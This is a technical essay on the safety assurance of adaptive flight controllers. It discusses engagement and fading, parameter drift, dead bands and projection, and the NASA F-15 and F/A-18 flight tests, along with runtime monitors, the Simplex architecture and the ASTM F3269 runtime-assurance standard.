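A controller that is stable while it learns can still take over at the wrong moment or learn something false. Safety objectives 3, 4 and 5 address these dangers by limiting when the adaptive part has control, how abruptly it engages or disengages, and what it learns from. Wilkinson and colleagues list only one or two techniques for each objective and do not discuss how the techniques might fail. Some of these failures show up in simple calculations, and others occurred in NASA's flight tests.

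### Deciding when to engage

For objective 3, Wilkinson and colleagues add a third possible trigger besides the pilot and the health monitor, a tool that estimates how reliable the controller's learned values are.

A health monitor can raise false alarms. Suppose that damage calling for adaptive control occurs once in 10 million flight hours and the monitor raises a false alarm once in 100,000 hours (both numbers are invented). The monitor would then engage the adaptive part on a healthy aircraft about 100 times for every case of real damage. Engineers could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more real damage.

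The adaptive part's behaviour in an undamaged aircraft may therefore matter as much as its behaviour in a damaged one. In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues describe a "do no harm" design goal for tests on an F/A-18 fighter, which required that adaptation not make an undamaged aircraft significantly harder to fly.

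Letting the pilot trigger learning avoids the monitor's false alarms but takes the pilot's time and attention. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) describes tests that NASA flew in 2006 with a modified F-15 fighter. The crew needed up to 14 switch and button presses to engage the learning with a simulated failure, and the control room checked each selection. The pilots found the sequence intuitive after enough training, but nobody would use it in an emergency. A single button would be quicker, though the pilot would still have to recognise that the trouble came from a change in the aircraft and not from turbulence or a bad instrument.

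### Preventing a jolt

Objective 4 concerns the moment of switching. Suppose that the controller's original pitch gain is 1.0, the learned gain is 1.8 and the pitch error is 5 degrees. An instant switch moves the elevator command from 5 degrees to 9 in one computing cycle. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend a fader, which blends the two controllers:

command = (1 − λ) × conventional command + λ × adaptive command

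The fader raises λ gradually from 0 to 1. If the fade takes two seconds and the computer runs 50 cycles a second, the elevator command changes by only 0.04 degrees per cycle.

But a slow fader also delays the help. Take the one-variable aircraft from the stability calculations, where θ describes how the aircraft behaves when left alone and θ̂ is the controller's estimate. Suppose that damage has raised θ to 4, that the conventional controller assumes it is 0, and that the adaptive one has the correct value. During a blend lasting T seconds, the pitch rate obeys

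x′ = (2 − 4t/T)x

A disturbance grows until the blend is halfway through, by a factor of e^(T/2), where T is the fader's duration in seconds. It grows to 2.7 times its original size with a two-second fader, and to almost 150 times with a ten-second fader. In an aircraft with several linked motions, a blend of two stable controllers can be unstable, so engineers have to verify the blend as well as each controller.

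Disengagement can be worse, because the conventional controller may be unable to fly the damaged aircraft. In the F-15 tests, Bomben and colleagues found all the engagement and disengagement transients benign, but they had excluded larger simulated failures because a sudden return to the conventional controller would have caused excessive transients. They also flew formation tests at a wider spacing than usual in case the system disengaged unexpectedly.

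Wilkinson and colleagues also want the controller to learn in the background before the trigger. It can then learn from ordinary flight, so nobody has to shake the aircraft with a special signal after engagement.

Background learning needs a suitable learning rule, however. The one-variable controller uses

θ̂′ = γex

This rule works because a better estimate reduces the tracking error e. If the estimate does not affect the elevator, the error never shrinks and the estimate keeps climbing. Suppose θ is 0.5, the learning rate γ is 1 and the pilot holds a command of 1 degree per second. Under the conventional controller, the error settles at 0.33 and the estimate rises by 0.44 every second, reaching about 27 after a minute. Engineers can avoid this by comparing the aircraft with a predictor that receives the control signal actually in use, as L1 controllers do.

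Even with a good rule, the system cannot learn the effects of damage before it happens. Background learning should help with ice, which builds up gradually. After a sudden failure, the stored values still describe the intact aircraft, and the controller needs time to learn new ones. One F-15 pilot noticed that the aircraft became much easier to fly after about 30 seconds in formation.

### How a steady disturbance corrupts the estimate

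Objective 5 is the hardest to check by watching the aircraft, because a controller can appear to fly well while its learned values get steadily worse. Add a small constant disturbance d to the one-variable aircraft, for example from a slightly bent surface:

x′ = θx + u + d

As in the gust example, the pilot commands no pitching (r = 0), so e equals x. With the controller's usual control signal, the equations become

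x′ = −(θ̂ − θ + 2)x + d

θ̂′ = γx²

The pitch rate settles much faster than the estimate changes, so it stays close to

x = d/(θ̂ − θ + 2)

Substituting this into the learning rule and integrating gives

(θ̂ − θ + 2)³ = 3γd²t + 8

if the estimate starts at the true value. The estimate therefore grows roughly as the cube root of 3γd²t and never stops. With θ = 2, γ = 10 and d = 0.1, it passes 10 within an hour:

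| Time | Estimate θ̂ (true value 2) | Tracking error, degrees per second | Delay at which the loop becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 0.050 | 300 milliseconds |
| 10 minutes | 5.7 | 0.017 | 175 milliseconds |
| 1 hour | 10.3 | 0.010 | 115 milliseconds |
| 8 hours | 20.5 | 0.005 | 65 milliseconds |

The tracking error keeps shrinking, so the controller seems to improve as it loses its tolerance for delay. The learned part of the control signal, θ̂x, stays at about 0.1, so a monitor that checks only commands would detect nothing. A tool that checks whether the learned values have settled could also miss the drift, because after an hour the estimate rises by only about 0.001 per second. Nguyen's slides show the same pattern, with the disturbance and the control signal staying bounded while the learned parameter grows without limit.

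The Lyapunov proof does not prevent this, because it assumed that there was no disturbance. With d included, the energy-like quantity V changes at the rate

V′ = −2e² + ed

which is positive whenever the error lies between 0 and d/2. Here that means any error below 0.05.

Random sensor noise also causes drift. When the pilot commands nothing, the learning rule squares the measured pitch rate, so positive and negative noise both push the estimate up. At the same learning rate, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees per second adds about 3.6 to the estimate every hour. This drift does not slow down, because learning cannot reduce sensor noise.

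### Dead bands

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest a dead band, a range of small errors that the controller does not learn from. With a dead band of 0.02 degrees per second, the one-variable controller stops learning when

0.1/(θ̂ − θ + 2) < 0.02

which happens once θ̂ exceeds θ by 3. With the values in the table, the estimate reaches 5 after six and a half minutes and stays there.

The dead band reduces tracking accuracy, because learning no longer removes errors smaller than 0.02. That is 2 percent of a command of 1 degree per second, but 20 percent of a command of 0.1. Preventing the drift from starting would require a dead band of 0.05, half the disturbance, and errors up to that size could then persist indefinitely.

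Engineers also have to know in advance how large the disturbance can be. If the disturbance doubles to 0.2, a dead band of 0.02 lets the estimate rise to 8 above the true value. Noise is easier to deal with. If it is normally distributed, a dead band of two standard deviations leaves about a quarter of the drift, and a dead band of four leaves about a thousandth.

Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest using Bayesian reasoning to update the parameters only when there is enough excitation. That would stop the drift in the example, since the aircraft is hardly moving. It would not help if a steady disturbance acted during a manoeuvre, as later happened to the F/A-18.

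### Bounds on the learned values

With projection, the controller follows its usual learning rule until the estimate reaches a fixed bound, then holds the estimate there for as long as the rule would move it past that bound. In the example, an upper bound of 3 stops the estimate after about a minute, leaving an error of 0.033.

Unlike a dead band, projection limits the damage without any knowledge of the disturbance. It also preserves the Lyapunov proof for the undisturbed aircraft. If the estimate is at its upper bound and the true value is lower, preventing a further increase can only help V decrease.

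This argument fails if the true value lies outside the bounds. Nguyen lists projection among the ways to make adaptive control more robust, but warns that the aircraft then follows commands less closely. Stability can still be a problem if the aircraft changes substantially.

### The F-15 tests

The F-15's conventional controller used a simple model of the aircraft to calculate how far to move each control surface. Three small neural networks, for roll, pitch and yaw, added corrections. Each network multiplied its inputs by learned weights and added up the results. The learning rule changed each weight in response to the error and the corresponding input, with an extra term to damp the change (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*).

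The engineers used both kinds of limit on learning. They set the dead bands at 120 percent of the errors they observed while flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator. They also limited the size of the weights.

The networks ran on a single research computer with no backup, so the engineers needed protection against a sudden wrong command. They designed a floating limiter, a window that slowly followed the networks' command. The command could change at full speed inside the window, but the limiter slowed its changes at the edge. The limiter disengaged the system if the command stayed at the edge too long or crossed a fixed outer boundary. The networks could therefore make small corrections quickly and large ones slowly. The limiter worked well in normal flying and disengaged the system only a few times, during aggressive flying. It would not catch the drift in the one-variable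 example, where the command hardly changes.

The team also restricted the tests to manoeuvres predicted to load the structure to no more than 70 percent of its design limit. Measured loads mostly stayed below that, but a few peaks reached 84 percent on the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll.

Two pilots tested the aircraft with two simulated failures. One failure made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to the angle of the airflow. The other froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. The pilots rated handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), and used a separate scale for pilot-induced oscillation (PIO). In a PIO, the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response and keep it oscillating. On the PIO scale, 1 means no undesirable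 motion and 4 means an oscillation that does not grow.

Learning generally helped with the canard failure, though one pilot found roll control slightly worse. In formation flight, the other pilot's PIO rating improved from 4 to 1, the same as for the undamaged aircraft. The results with the frozen stabilator were mixed:

| Task | Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | PIO rating without learning | PIO rating with learning |
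|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation | Normal position | A | 3 | 4, then 3 |
| Formation | Normal position | B | 4 | 2 in pitch, 4 in roll |
| Formation | 2 degrees off | A | 2 | 1 |
| Formation | 2 degrees off | B | 2 | 2 in pitch, 5 in roll |
| Tracking a turning aircraft | Normal position | A | 2 | 3 |
| Tracking a turning aircraft | Normal position | B | 2 in pitch, 2 in roll | 5 in pitch, 1 in roll |
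| Tracking a turning aircraft | 2 degrees off | B | 2 in pitch, 2 in roll | 4 in pitch, 2 in roll |

With the stabilator frozen 4 degrees off, learning barely changed either pilot's PIO ratings. Bomben and colleagues conclude that the networks reduced some of the unwanted coupling between pitch and roll but made the aircraft much more prone to PIO in pitch. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report a tendency to PIO in roll instead, but the two accounts are compatible because they evaluated only formation flight, where the problem was mainly in roll.

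Part of the trouble probably arose because the system learned from normal tracking errors. An abrupt command, such as full stick for a roll, always causes a brief tracking error, even in a healthy aircraft. Bomben and colleagues found that these errors tended to drive the weights towards high gains, which can cause sustained oscillations. Ordinary sensor noise and disturbances did not harm the learning, so the F-15's limits seem to have met objective 5 for small errors but not for large ones.

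A one-point difference means little with two pilots and few repetitions. The pilots also got used to the failures as the tests became harder, and Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who would face only the severe failures. Pilot A rated the handling 6 with the frozen stabilator and 3 with the same failure on a later flight, both times without learning. Pilot B's PIO ratings for pitch tracking rose from 2 to 5 and from 2 to 4, which is harder to attribute to chance.

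### The F/A-18 tests

NASA's next tests, completed in January 2011, used simpler controllers. Pavlock, Larson and Less write in *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research* that the aim was to find out whether engineers could adequately test a very simple adaptive controller by traditional methods and still get a useful gain in safety. Five pilots took part in ten research flights.

The safety limits kept the consequences of a mistake small. The research system could take control only within a range of speeds and altitudes where even a control surface moving to its stop at full speed would not overload the aircraft. The software disengaged automatically outside this range, so safety did not depend on the pilot's reaction time. Before engaging, the system entered an "armed" state, in which the research computer calculated commands while the normal computer kept control. The engineers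 also reused the idea of the floating limiter.

They compared a non-adaptive controller with three adaptive versions of increasing complexity. Each version had a different weakness:

| Adaptive version | How it learned | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | Effectively one learned value each for pitch and roll | Learned too much in simulation and became unstable when it could not remove the error |
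| Modified | Same values, with damping and slower learning during large motions | Severe PIO in roll on one flight |
| Most complex | Extra learned values for disturbances | Made the healthy aircraft harder to fly |

All three versions helped with simulated losses of damping, which is the aircraft's natural resistance to pitching and rolling. They made it easier to bring the aircraft to a target position, but helped less, or less consistently, when the pilot had to hold it there precisely.

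The most complex version usually received the best ratings when there was a failure. But one pilot gave it a 5 for acquiring the target on the healthy aircraft, well short of satisfactory, and reported repeated overshoots. Hanson and colleagues found that one of its extra values was changing how the aircraft responded to the stick, which made the response hard to predict. This version needs a reliable trigger more than the others do, because a false alarm would degrade a healthy aircraft.

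The severe PIO resembles the drift calculation, but it took a few seconds instead of an hour. The modified controller had learned the right value to compensate for the lost roll damping. The aircraft then flew too close to the wingtip vortex of the aircraft ahead, which produced a steady roll error. This error drove the learned value to zero, which brought the failure back, and then to the opposite of the correct value, which roughly doubled the failure's effect.

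Hanson and colleagues propose a high-pass filter, which removes the steady part of a signal before the controller learns from it. They had already used one successfully in pitch. The filter suits this case better than a dead band because it can remove a steady error of any size. However, it would also prevent the controller from learning from a steady error caused by real damage, so another part of the controller would have to correct that error.

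Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues tested failures that mixed pitch and roll in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*. When a roll command also caused pitching, the most complex version of the controller brought ratings for precise tracking back to the healthy aircraft's level. With a frozen stabilator, one pilot rated every version the same. The other preferred the simplest and found the modified version took more effort, because one of its learned values kept oscillating. Features that the engineers had added to prevent excessive learning caused the oscillation, so limits on learning need verification too.

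In that test, the most complex version greatly reduced the tracking error without improving the ratings. A controller could therefore meet a requirement that limits only the tracking error even if pilots find it no better. Pavlock and colleagues also report that pilots met unexpected "pitch bobbles" while getting into position for a test, because the simulations had mostly left out what happened between test points. To meet objective 3, the developers would have to examine every situation in which the adaptive part is engaged, not just the emergency it is meant for.

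### How tight the limits should be

Tight bounds leave engineers fewer learned values to verify and limit how far the controller can drift. In the one-variable example, the choice of an upper bound on θ̂ has these effects:

| Upper bound on θ̂ | Largest θ at which the aircraft remains stable | Delay a healthy aircraft (θ = 2) tolerates if θ̂ drifts to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just under 5 | 250 milliseconds |
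| 6 | Just under 8 | 170 milliseconds |
| 10 | Just under 12 | 120 milliseconds |

If damage raises θ to 6, a controller with a bound of 3 cannot save the aircraft, however well it learns. A bound of 10 would allow it to recover, but would give less protection against false learning in every ordinary flight.

The flight tests do not show which is better. The F-15 pilots could cope with the failures that were safe enough to simulate, and the conventional controller was already fairly robust to them, so Bomben and colleagues had difficulty telling how much the networks contributed. The damping failures on the F/A-18 closely matched the values that the controllers could learn. The frozen stabilator was a less close match, and its results were mixed on both aircraft.

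The F-15 controller also needed a great deal of tuning, which Bomben and colleagues say "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". This is a serious objection to justifying adaptation by its ability to handle unforeseen failures. A developer can make a stronger case by claiming credit only for a stated set of failures, choosing bounds that cover them, and verifying the controller throughout that range. The controller might still help with other damage, but the safety case should not depend on that.

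A compromise would be to use narrow bounds in normal flight and widen them when the health monitor reports damage. In the example, the bound could stay at 3 until that report and then rise to 10. A healthy aircraft would still tolerate a 250-millisecond delay unless a false alarm had widened the bound. The developer would therefore also need evidence of how often the monitor raises false alarms.

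## Monitoring the system while it operates

A proof of stability is only as good as its assumptions, and developers cannot be sure that every assumption will hold through years of service. Safety objective 2 therefore requires the adaptive algorithm to remain stable and converge in flight as well as on paper. Wilkinson and colleagues want a runtime monitor to start a recovery in any of these cases:

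- The monitor observes that stability or convergence has failed.
- An assumption or limit behind the proof no longer holds, so nobody can be sure of stability.
- The computer is running short of the time or memory that the controller needs.

They also want limiters on the inputs and on the learned values. If engineers verified the controller for pitch rates up to 10 degrees per second, their analysis doesn't cover a reading of 14, even if every learned gain is within its range.

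Developers need several kinds of monitor because each one misses some failures. When a steady disturbance made the estimate drift, the tracking error shrank, so a monitor that checked only that error would not have raised an alarm. A limiter that capped the estimate at 6 would have stopped the drift after about 12 minutes, but it would not protect against damage that made a permitted value unsafe.

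Stability is harder to measure than a gain, because an aircraft can fly smoothly until shortly before it becomes unstable. Jacklin describes a method NASA developed for the X-38, a crew return vehicle. The method added small movements of the elevator and rudder at chosen frequencies and calculated the stability margins from the response. The results agreed well with a detailed simulation. Jacklin suggests extending the method to adaptive controllers, though each measurement would apply only to the gains in use at the time.

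### The confidence and envelope tools

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend two software tools for objective 2, both connected with NASA's research on neural networks in flight control. One of them, the confidence tool, estimates how reliable a network's output is. Gupta and Schumann explain in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* that it calculates an error bar around the output while the network operates. According to Jacklin, the tool uses a Bayesian statistical model that was originally for networks trained in advance, and NASA later extended it to networks that learn in flight.

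A network with a single weight shows roughly how this works:

output = w × input

Suppose the network learns w from 100 readings with random noise of standard deviation 0.2. The uncertainty in w is 0.2 divided by the square root of the sum of the squared inputs. If every input was 0.1, as in a quiet flight, the uncertainty in w is 0.2, so the output at an input of 5 is uncertain by 1. If every input was 1, the uncertainty in w is 0.02, and the output at 5 is uncertain by only 0.1. The error bar therefore shows whether the network has learned enough for a large manoeuvre.

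However, the error bar is correct only if the statistical model is correct. A steady disturbance of 0.1 in the quiet flight would shift the learned weight by 1, which is five times the calculated uncertainty. The tool would still report the same confidence, because its model assumes that the noise averages out.

The envelope tool predicts regions of instability so that the controller can avoid them. The one-variable controller, for example, becomes unstable when the pilot holds a command above about 6.2 degrees per second, with θ at 0, a learning rate of 1 and a delay of 50 milliseconds in the loop. A tool given the learning rate and the delay could limit the command before that point. It would need a model of the aircraft, though, so damage could make its prediction wrong just when the pilot needed it.

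### Moving part of the certification into flight

Adaptive systems complete part of their own design during operation. Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, argues that part of the assurance should therefore happen then too. He suggests monitoring the assumptions of the safety case.

In the earlier pitch example, the safety case assumed that c, the effect of the elevator, was at most 0.8. The controller can check this in flight. Because

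next error = (1 − cK) × error

it can calculate c from the gain and two successive errors. If the gain K is 1 and the error falls from 5 degrees to 0.5 in one step, c is 0.9 and the assumption has failed. In practice, the monitor would average many steps so that a single gust did not mislead it. The system could then lower the upper limit on the gain from 2.0 to 1.77, which restores the required rate of recovery for the new value of c.

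Rushby (2008) points out in his *Runtime Certification* slides that a failed assumption may not matter in the current situation, so the system might only log it and wait for clearer signs of trouble. If the system does act, he adds that it probably needs a sensible recovery action.

Rushby favors monitoring assumptions over requirements because software developed to the highest level of DO-178B rarely violates its low-level requirements. In the A340 fuel emergency, the requirements themselves were faulty, so checking the program against them would not have revealed the problem. A system-level check, such as whether the fuel pumps had activated at least once in the past hour, could have detected it. The check needs a time limit because without one, a monitor could never detect a failure to start, since the pumps might still start later.

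Some assumptions are hard to monitor. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild excursions because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. The unit that supplied the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart program assumed that at most one was faulty. Checking this assumption directly would have required identifying the faulty accelerometers, which Rushby thinks was not feasible.

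For such cases he proposes anomaly detection, a technique from computer security. Developers record how the software behaves during thorough testing, and a monitor raises an alarm if the software behaves differently in service. This seems better suited to conventional software than to an adaptive controller. The controller's learned values may become dangerous while the program follows the same paths as in testing, and an alarm about unfamiliar learned values may mean only that the controller is adapting as intended.

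Rushby also describes a more ambitious version, in which software on the aircraft generates a controller during the flight, along with a proof that the controller is safe. He concedes that this is harder for adaptive control than for planning or diagnosis, because the models mix continuous motion with discrete decisions.

He admits that the name "runtime certification" is somewhat provocative, and he does not want the practice to replace assurance before deployment. Regulators would still have to approve the monitors and the responses in advance. Some of the evidence would be collected in flight, which helps only if the aircraft can do something useful when that evidence is unfavorable.

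### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex architecture, which Rushby credits to the computer scientist Lui Sha, is one way to provide a useful response. It combines an unverified controller, which may learn freely, with a fallback controller that developers have fully verified. It works as follows:

1. Before flight, engineers calculate the set of states from which the fallback controller can bring the aircraft back to steady flight.
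2. They draw a boundary some distance inside that set.
3. In flight, the adaptive controller moves the elevator while the fallback controller stands ready.
4. In every computing cycle, the monitor compares the aircraft's measured state with the boundary.
5. If the aircraft reaches the boundary, a switch disconnects the adaptive controller and gives the elevator to the fallback controller.
6. The fallback controller steadies the aircraft. The designers decide in advance whether the adaptive controller may resume, and under what conditions.

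Rushby suggests that the monitor track a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity used in stability proofs. The function measures how far the aircraft is from steady flight, and its value does not increase under the fallback controller.

With this arrangement, the developers do not have to prove that the adaptive controller is stable. They must instead prove properties of the boundary, the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller, none of which learns.

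If the adaptive controller resumed in step 6 as soon as the aircraft was back inside the boundary, it might push the aircraft out again at once, and the two controllers could alternate several times a second. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA, specifies that switching between the main and backup functions must not introduce instability. Designers could require the aircraft to stay well inside the boundary for several seconds before the adaptive controller resumes, or leave the fallback controller in charge until landing.

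### Where to put the boundary

The boundary has to allow for the time it takes to detect a problem and switch, and for the limits of what the fallback controller can do. The one-variable aircraft shows how to calculate it:

x′ = θx + u

Here x is again the pitch rate and u the control signal. Suppose θ is 2, so that an uncorrected disturbance grows, and the elevator's stops keep u between −10 and 10. The fallback controller can reduce a positive pitch rate only if 2x − 10 is negative, so it can recover from any pitch rate below 5 degrees per second.

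Now suppose that the adaptive controller fails in the worst possible way when the pitch rate is x₀, and holds u at 10 until the fallback controller takes over T seconds later. The pitch rate has by then reached

(x₀ + 5)e^(2T) − 5

This must still be below 5, so the monitor has to act while

x₀ < 10e^(−2T) − 5

The same calculation for an aircraft with damage that raises θ to 4 gives a much smaller envelope:

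| Time to detect and switch | Boundary, healthy aircraft (θ = 2) | Boundary, damaged aircraft (θ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 degrees per second | 2.5 degrees per second |
| 0.1 seconds | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 seconds | 1.7 | None |
| 0.3 seconds | 0.5 | None |

With a delay of 0.2 seconds before the switch takes effect, the healthy aircraft loses two-thirds of its envelope. The damaged aircraft has no envelope, because the adaptive controller could push it beyond recovery in that time, even from steady flight.

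Engineers can recover some of this space by limiting the adaptive controller's authority. If its signal must stay between −4 and 4 while the fallback controller may use the full range, the healthy aircraft's boundary at 0.2 seconds moves out from 1.7 to 2.7. But the adaptive controller can then do less when the aircraft needs a large correction.

Another option is a safety filter, which corrects individual commands and so avoids an abrupt change of controller. But it too depends on a model of the aircraft and has to act in time.

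### The ASTM standard

The standards organisation ASTM International has a standard practice, F3269, for runtime assurance, which in Brat and Pai's terms means monitoring a system and triggering a response such as a recovery, a warning or a shutdown. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the goal is for the FAA to accept monitors and architectures built to the standard as sufficient. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the November 2021 edition, F3269-21, broadened the title to aircraft systems in general. The standards distributor iTeh lists adaptive flight controls based on neural networks among the 2021 edition's example uses.

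F3269-21 requires assured data for the safety monitor and a recovery function whose output is available when it is selected. Exactly one function may supply the output at any time. Developers must build the components of the runtime assurance system to the level of assurance the safety assessment requires, and the design must handle the transients and delays that switching causes.

NASA's recommendations mostly agree with the standard, but Brat and Pai disagree with it about the adaptive part. The standard supports using functions that have not gone through traditional assurance, but Brat and Pai insist that runtime assurance does not relieve developers of any obligation to assure the function inside the envelope, partly because the parts could interact hazardously. They note that the standard warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function, and that developers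 need an assurance process to tell whether a design is poor.

A simple calculation partly supports them. Suppose that the monitor and the fallback controller together fail once in every 10,000 times the aircraft reaches the boundary. To keep the resulting failures below one in a billion flight hours, the adaptive controller must not take the aircraft to the boundary more than once in 100,000 hours. Someone still has to show that it meets this limit, but that is much easier than showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours. The architecture therefore justifies relaxing the requirements on the adaptive controller, but not removing them completely.

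### Trials with learned software

Before the tests of learning in 2006, NASA's F-15 made 15 flights with a neural network that engineers had already trained on the aircraft's aerodynamic data, according to FlightGlobal. The flights covered altitudes from 16,000 to 34,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.6 to 1.2, and included simple pitch and roll inputs and changes in the angle of the airflow. These trials could show that the network worked in part of the flight envelope, but not how a controller would behave while it was still learning.

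For the later system, the engineers put the learning algorithm on a separate processor and developed its software to a lower class than the main control laws. The control laws ran on four redundant channels, as Bosworth's slides on the project show, and the floating limiter sat between them and the learning algorithm. This is close to the arrangement in the ASTM standard, in which more trusted software limits the corrections computed by less trusted software. However, the flights were a limited test of the fallback because they left out the larger failures.

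Taxiing is a less demanding task for learned software. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann study an uncrewed aircraft that uses a camera and a deep neural network to follow the centre of a runway. They extend a statistical analysis tool to help developers meet EASA's assurance objectives for machine learning, and they combine that analysis with monitoring during operation.

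On the ground, the fallback can be to brake. Suppose the aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second and the network steers it 5 degrees off the correct heading. If the monitor takes half a second to react and the brakes then slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second, it travels 30 metres before it stops and drifts 2.6 metres sideways. A boundary 3 metres inside the edge of the safe area would be enough to keep it within that area. An aircraft in flight has no equally simple way to stop, so success on the runway is little evidence that a fallback controller can rescue a damaged aircraft in the air.

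The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, carried by military aircraft, is the most developed example in service, although it does not learn. It warns the pilot of an imminent crash into the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond. Brat and Pai cite it as a successful case of runtime assurance. It shows that an automatic takeover can work when the danger is well defined and the recovery is a known manoeuvre.

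### Missed and false alarms

A monitor can fail by measuring the wrong thing or by raising the alarm too late. Suppose engineers set the pitch-rate boundary at 3.2 degrees per second, the correct value for a healthy aircraft with a delay of 0.1 seconds. If damage then raises θ to 4, the fallback controller cannot recover from any pitch rate above 2.5 degrees per second. The monitor still works as designed, but it hands over control at 3.2, when the fallback controller can no longer recover the aircraft.

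Reducing false alarms can make late alarms more likely. Suppose the boundary is at 1.7 degrees per second, the pilot holds a pitch rate of 1.5, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. About 2 percent of readings then exceed the boundary, which at 50 readings a second means more than one false alarm every second. Engineers could require five high readings in a row. If the noise in each reading is independent, false alarms then occur only about once in 39 days of continuous flying at that pitch rate. But the extra readings delay the alarm by another 80 milliseconds, so the boundary has to drop to 0.7 for the alarm to come in time, and the pilot can no longer fly at 1.5. A less noisy sensor would be a better solution. With a standard deviation of 0.03, single readings would cause a false alarm less than once in 40 years.

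The harm from a false alarm depends on which controller takes over. In the Simplex arrangement, a false alarm on a healthy aircraft brings in a verified controller, so the aircraft loses some performance but remains safe. Brat and Pai accept that a more critical monitor may justify a higher rate of false alarms. When the alarm instead brings in the adaptive controller, as the health monitor does in the running example, a mistake is much more serious. Rushby limits this part of the risk to

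(1 − f) × c × P

where f is the proportion of flights that need adaptation, c is the cost of adapting when it is not needed, and P is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause a false switch. Almost no flights need adaptation, so 1 − f is close to 1 and gives no protection. If one false switch in a thousand destroyed the aircraft, and the developers allowed one such loss in a billion flights, P would have to be below one in a million. The formula is an upper limit, since a flawed monitor need not fail on every flight, but it is hard to imagine how anyone could demonstrate such a small P. Rushby thinks the likeliest flaw is in the safety case, which would lead developers to monitor the wrong property correctly.

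False alarms may also be most likely in an emergency. On 12 May 1997, the crew of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a major loss of control when their flight displays reset. A monitoring mechanism had treated the indicated roll rate, over 40 degrees per second, as implausible. The roll rate was real, and losing the displays jeopardised the recovery. A false alarm rate estimated from normal flights would not have predicted this.

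### Shared causes of failure

Multiplying failure probabilities only works if the failures are independent. In the earlier calculation, the adaptive controller took the aircraft to the boundary once in 100,000 hours, and the protection failed in one of every 10,000 of those cases, for a combined rate of one in a billion hours. Suppose 1 percent of those cases result from a sensor fault that also prevents the monitor from raising the alarm. The combined rate rises to about one in 10 million hours, a hundred times worse. Making the monitor's software more reliable would barely help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the sensor.

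Brat and Pai therefore recommend that the monitor and the backup keep working in conditions that cause the main function to fail, and that both have trusted inputs. In the Boeing 777 incident, a monitor that relied on the same faulty unit as the autopilot would have received the same false data. Similarly, a monitor for the taxiing aircraft needs a position measurement that does not come from the camera.

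The A340's fuel computers had a related weakness. The aircraft had backup systems, but their activation depended on the faulty computers' own status reports. The computers reported that they had not both failed, so the backups did not come into use.

Developers of conventional systems often guard against shared faults by having two different programs calculate the same answer and comparing the results. Jacklin explains that this is difficult with adaptive controllers because two of them could reach the same final state by different routes, so their commands might disagree along the way even though both were working correctly. The comparison would then cause false alarms, or engineers would have to make it so tolerant that it missed real faults. A simple fallback controller avoids this problem because its commands don't need to match those of the adaptive one.

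### Rushby's argument about damaged aircraft

The usual argument for adaptive flight control is that it could save a damaged aircraft. Rushby accepts that monitored systems can be certified to some extent, but doubts that this helps when the aircraft is damaged.

He argues that any certificate for a damaged aircraft has to rest on an assumption about the damage. Certification is conceptually an ordinary problem for damage that fits the assumption, but for any other damage developers have only weak evidence from simulation. He finds it almost impossible to state a useful assumption. Assuming damage to "any part of one control surface" leaves open whether the part came off cleanly or is still flapping. Assuming damage to "any one actuator" is clearer, but building in a spare actuator would be a better remedy. He concludes that developers may as well assume that the aircraft is undamaged.

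That leaves two designs. In one, a conventional controller flies the healthy aircraft and an adaptive one takes over after damage, which requires the switchover that he considers impossible to certify. In the other, an adaptive controller flies all the time inside a Simplex envelope. This works until the aircraft is damaged. The fallback controller may then be unable to fly it, as in the damaged column of the table, so someone or something has to decide to remove the envelope, which is the same switchover problem.

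Rushby is also unconvinced by the accidents that supporters of adaptive control cite. After a DC-10 lost its hydraulics, its crew flew it to Sioux City using only engine thrust, and a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh when its rudder moved to its stop. In both cases he would have preferred a better aircraft to adaptive control. For recovery from unusual attitudes, he suggests an outer control loop that can fly aerobatic manoeuvres and leaves the basic controls unchanged. Jacklin describes a product somewhat like this, a Garmin autopilot for Cirrus aircraft with a button that levels the wings from as much as 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. This levelling function was certified as part of the autopilot and involves no learning.

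One reply is that developers can describe damage by its effect instead of its cause. If they can say that θ stays below 6, or that the elevator keeps at least a fifth of its effect, they don't need to say which part of the tail is missing. NASA's engineers did something similar when they tested the F-15 with an abrupt change in stability that simulated a failure. Describing the effect answers much of the objection for failures that engineers can reduce to a few numbers. It works less well for the flapping surface, whose effect may change from second to second and mix pitch with roll.

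The claim that automatic switchover is impossible to certify also seems too strong as a general rule, because the ground collision system takes control automatically and pilots fly with it. But that system is military, and it switches to a fixed manoeuvre on a healthy aircraft, whereas Rushby is worried about a switch to learned values on a damaged one.

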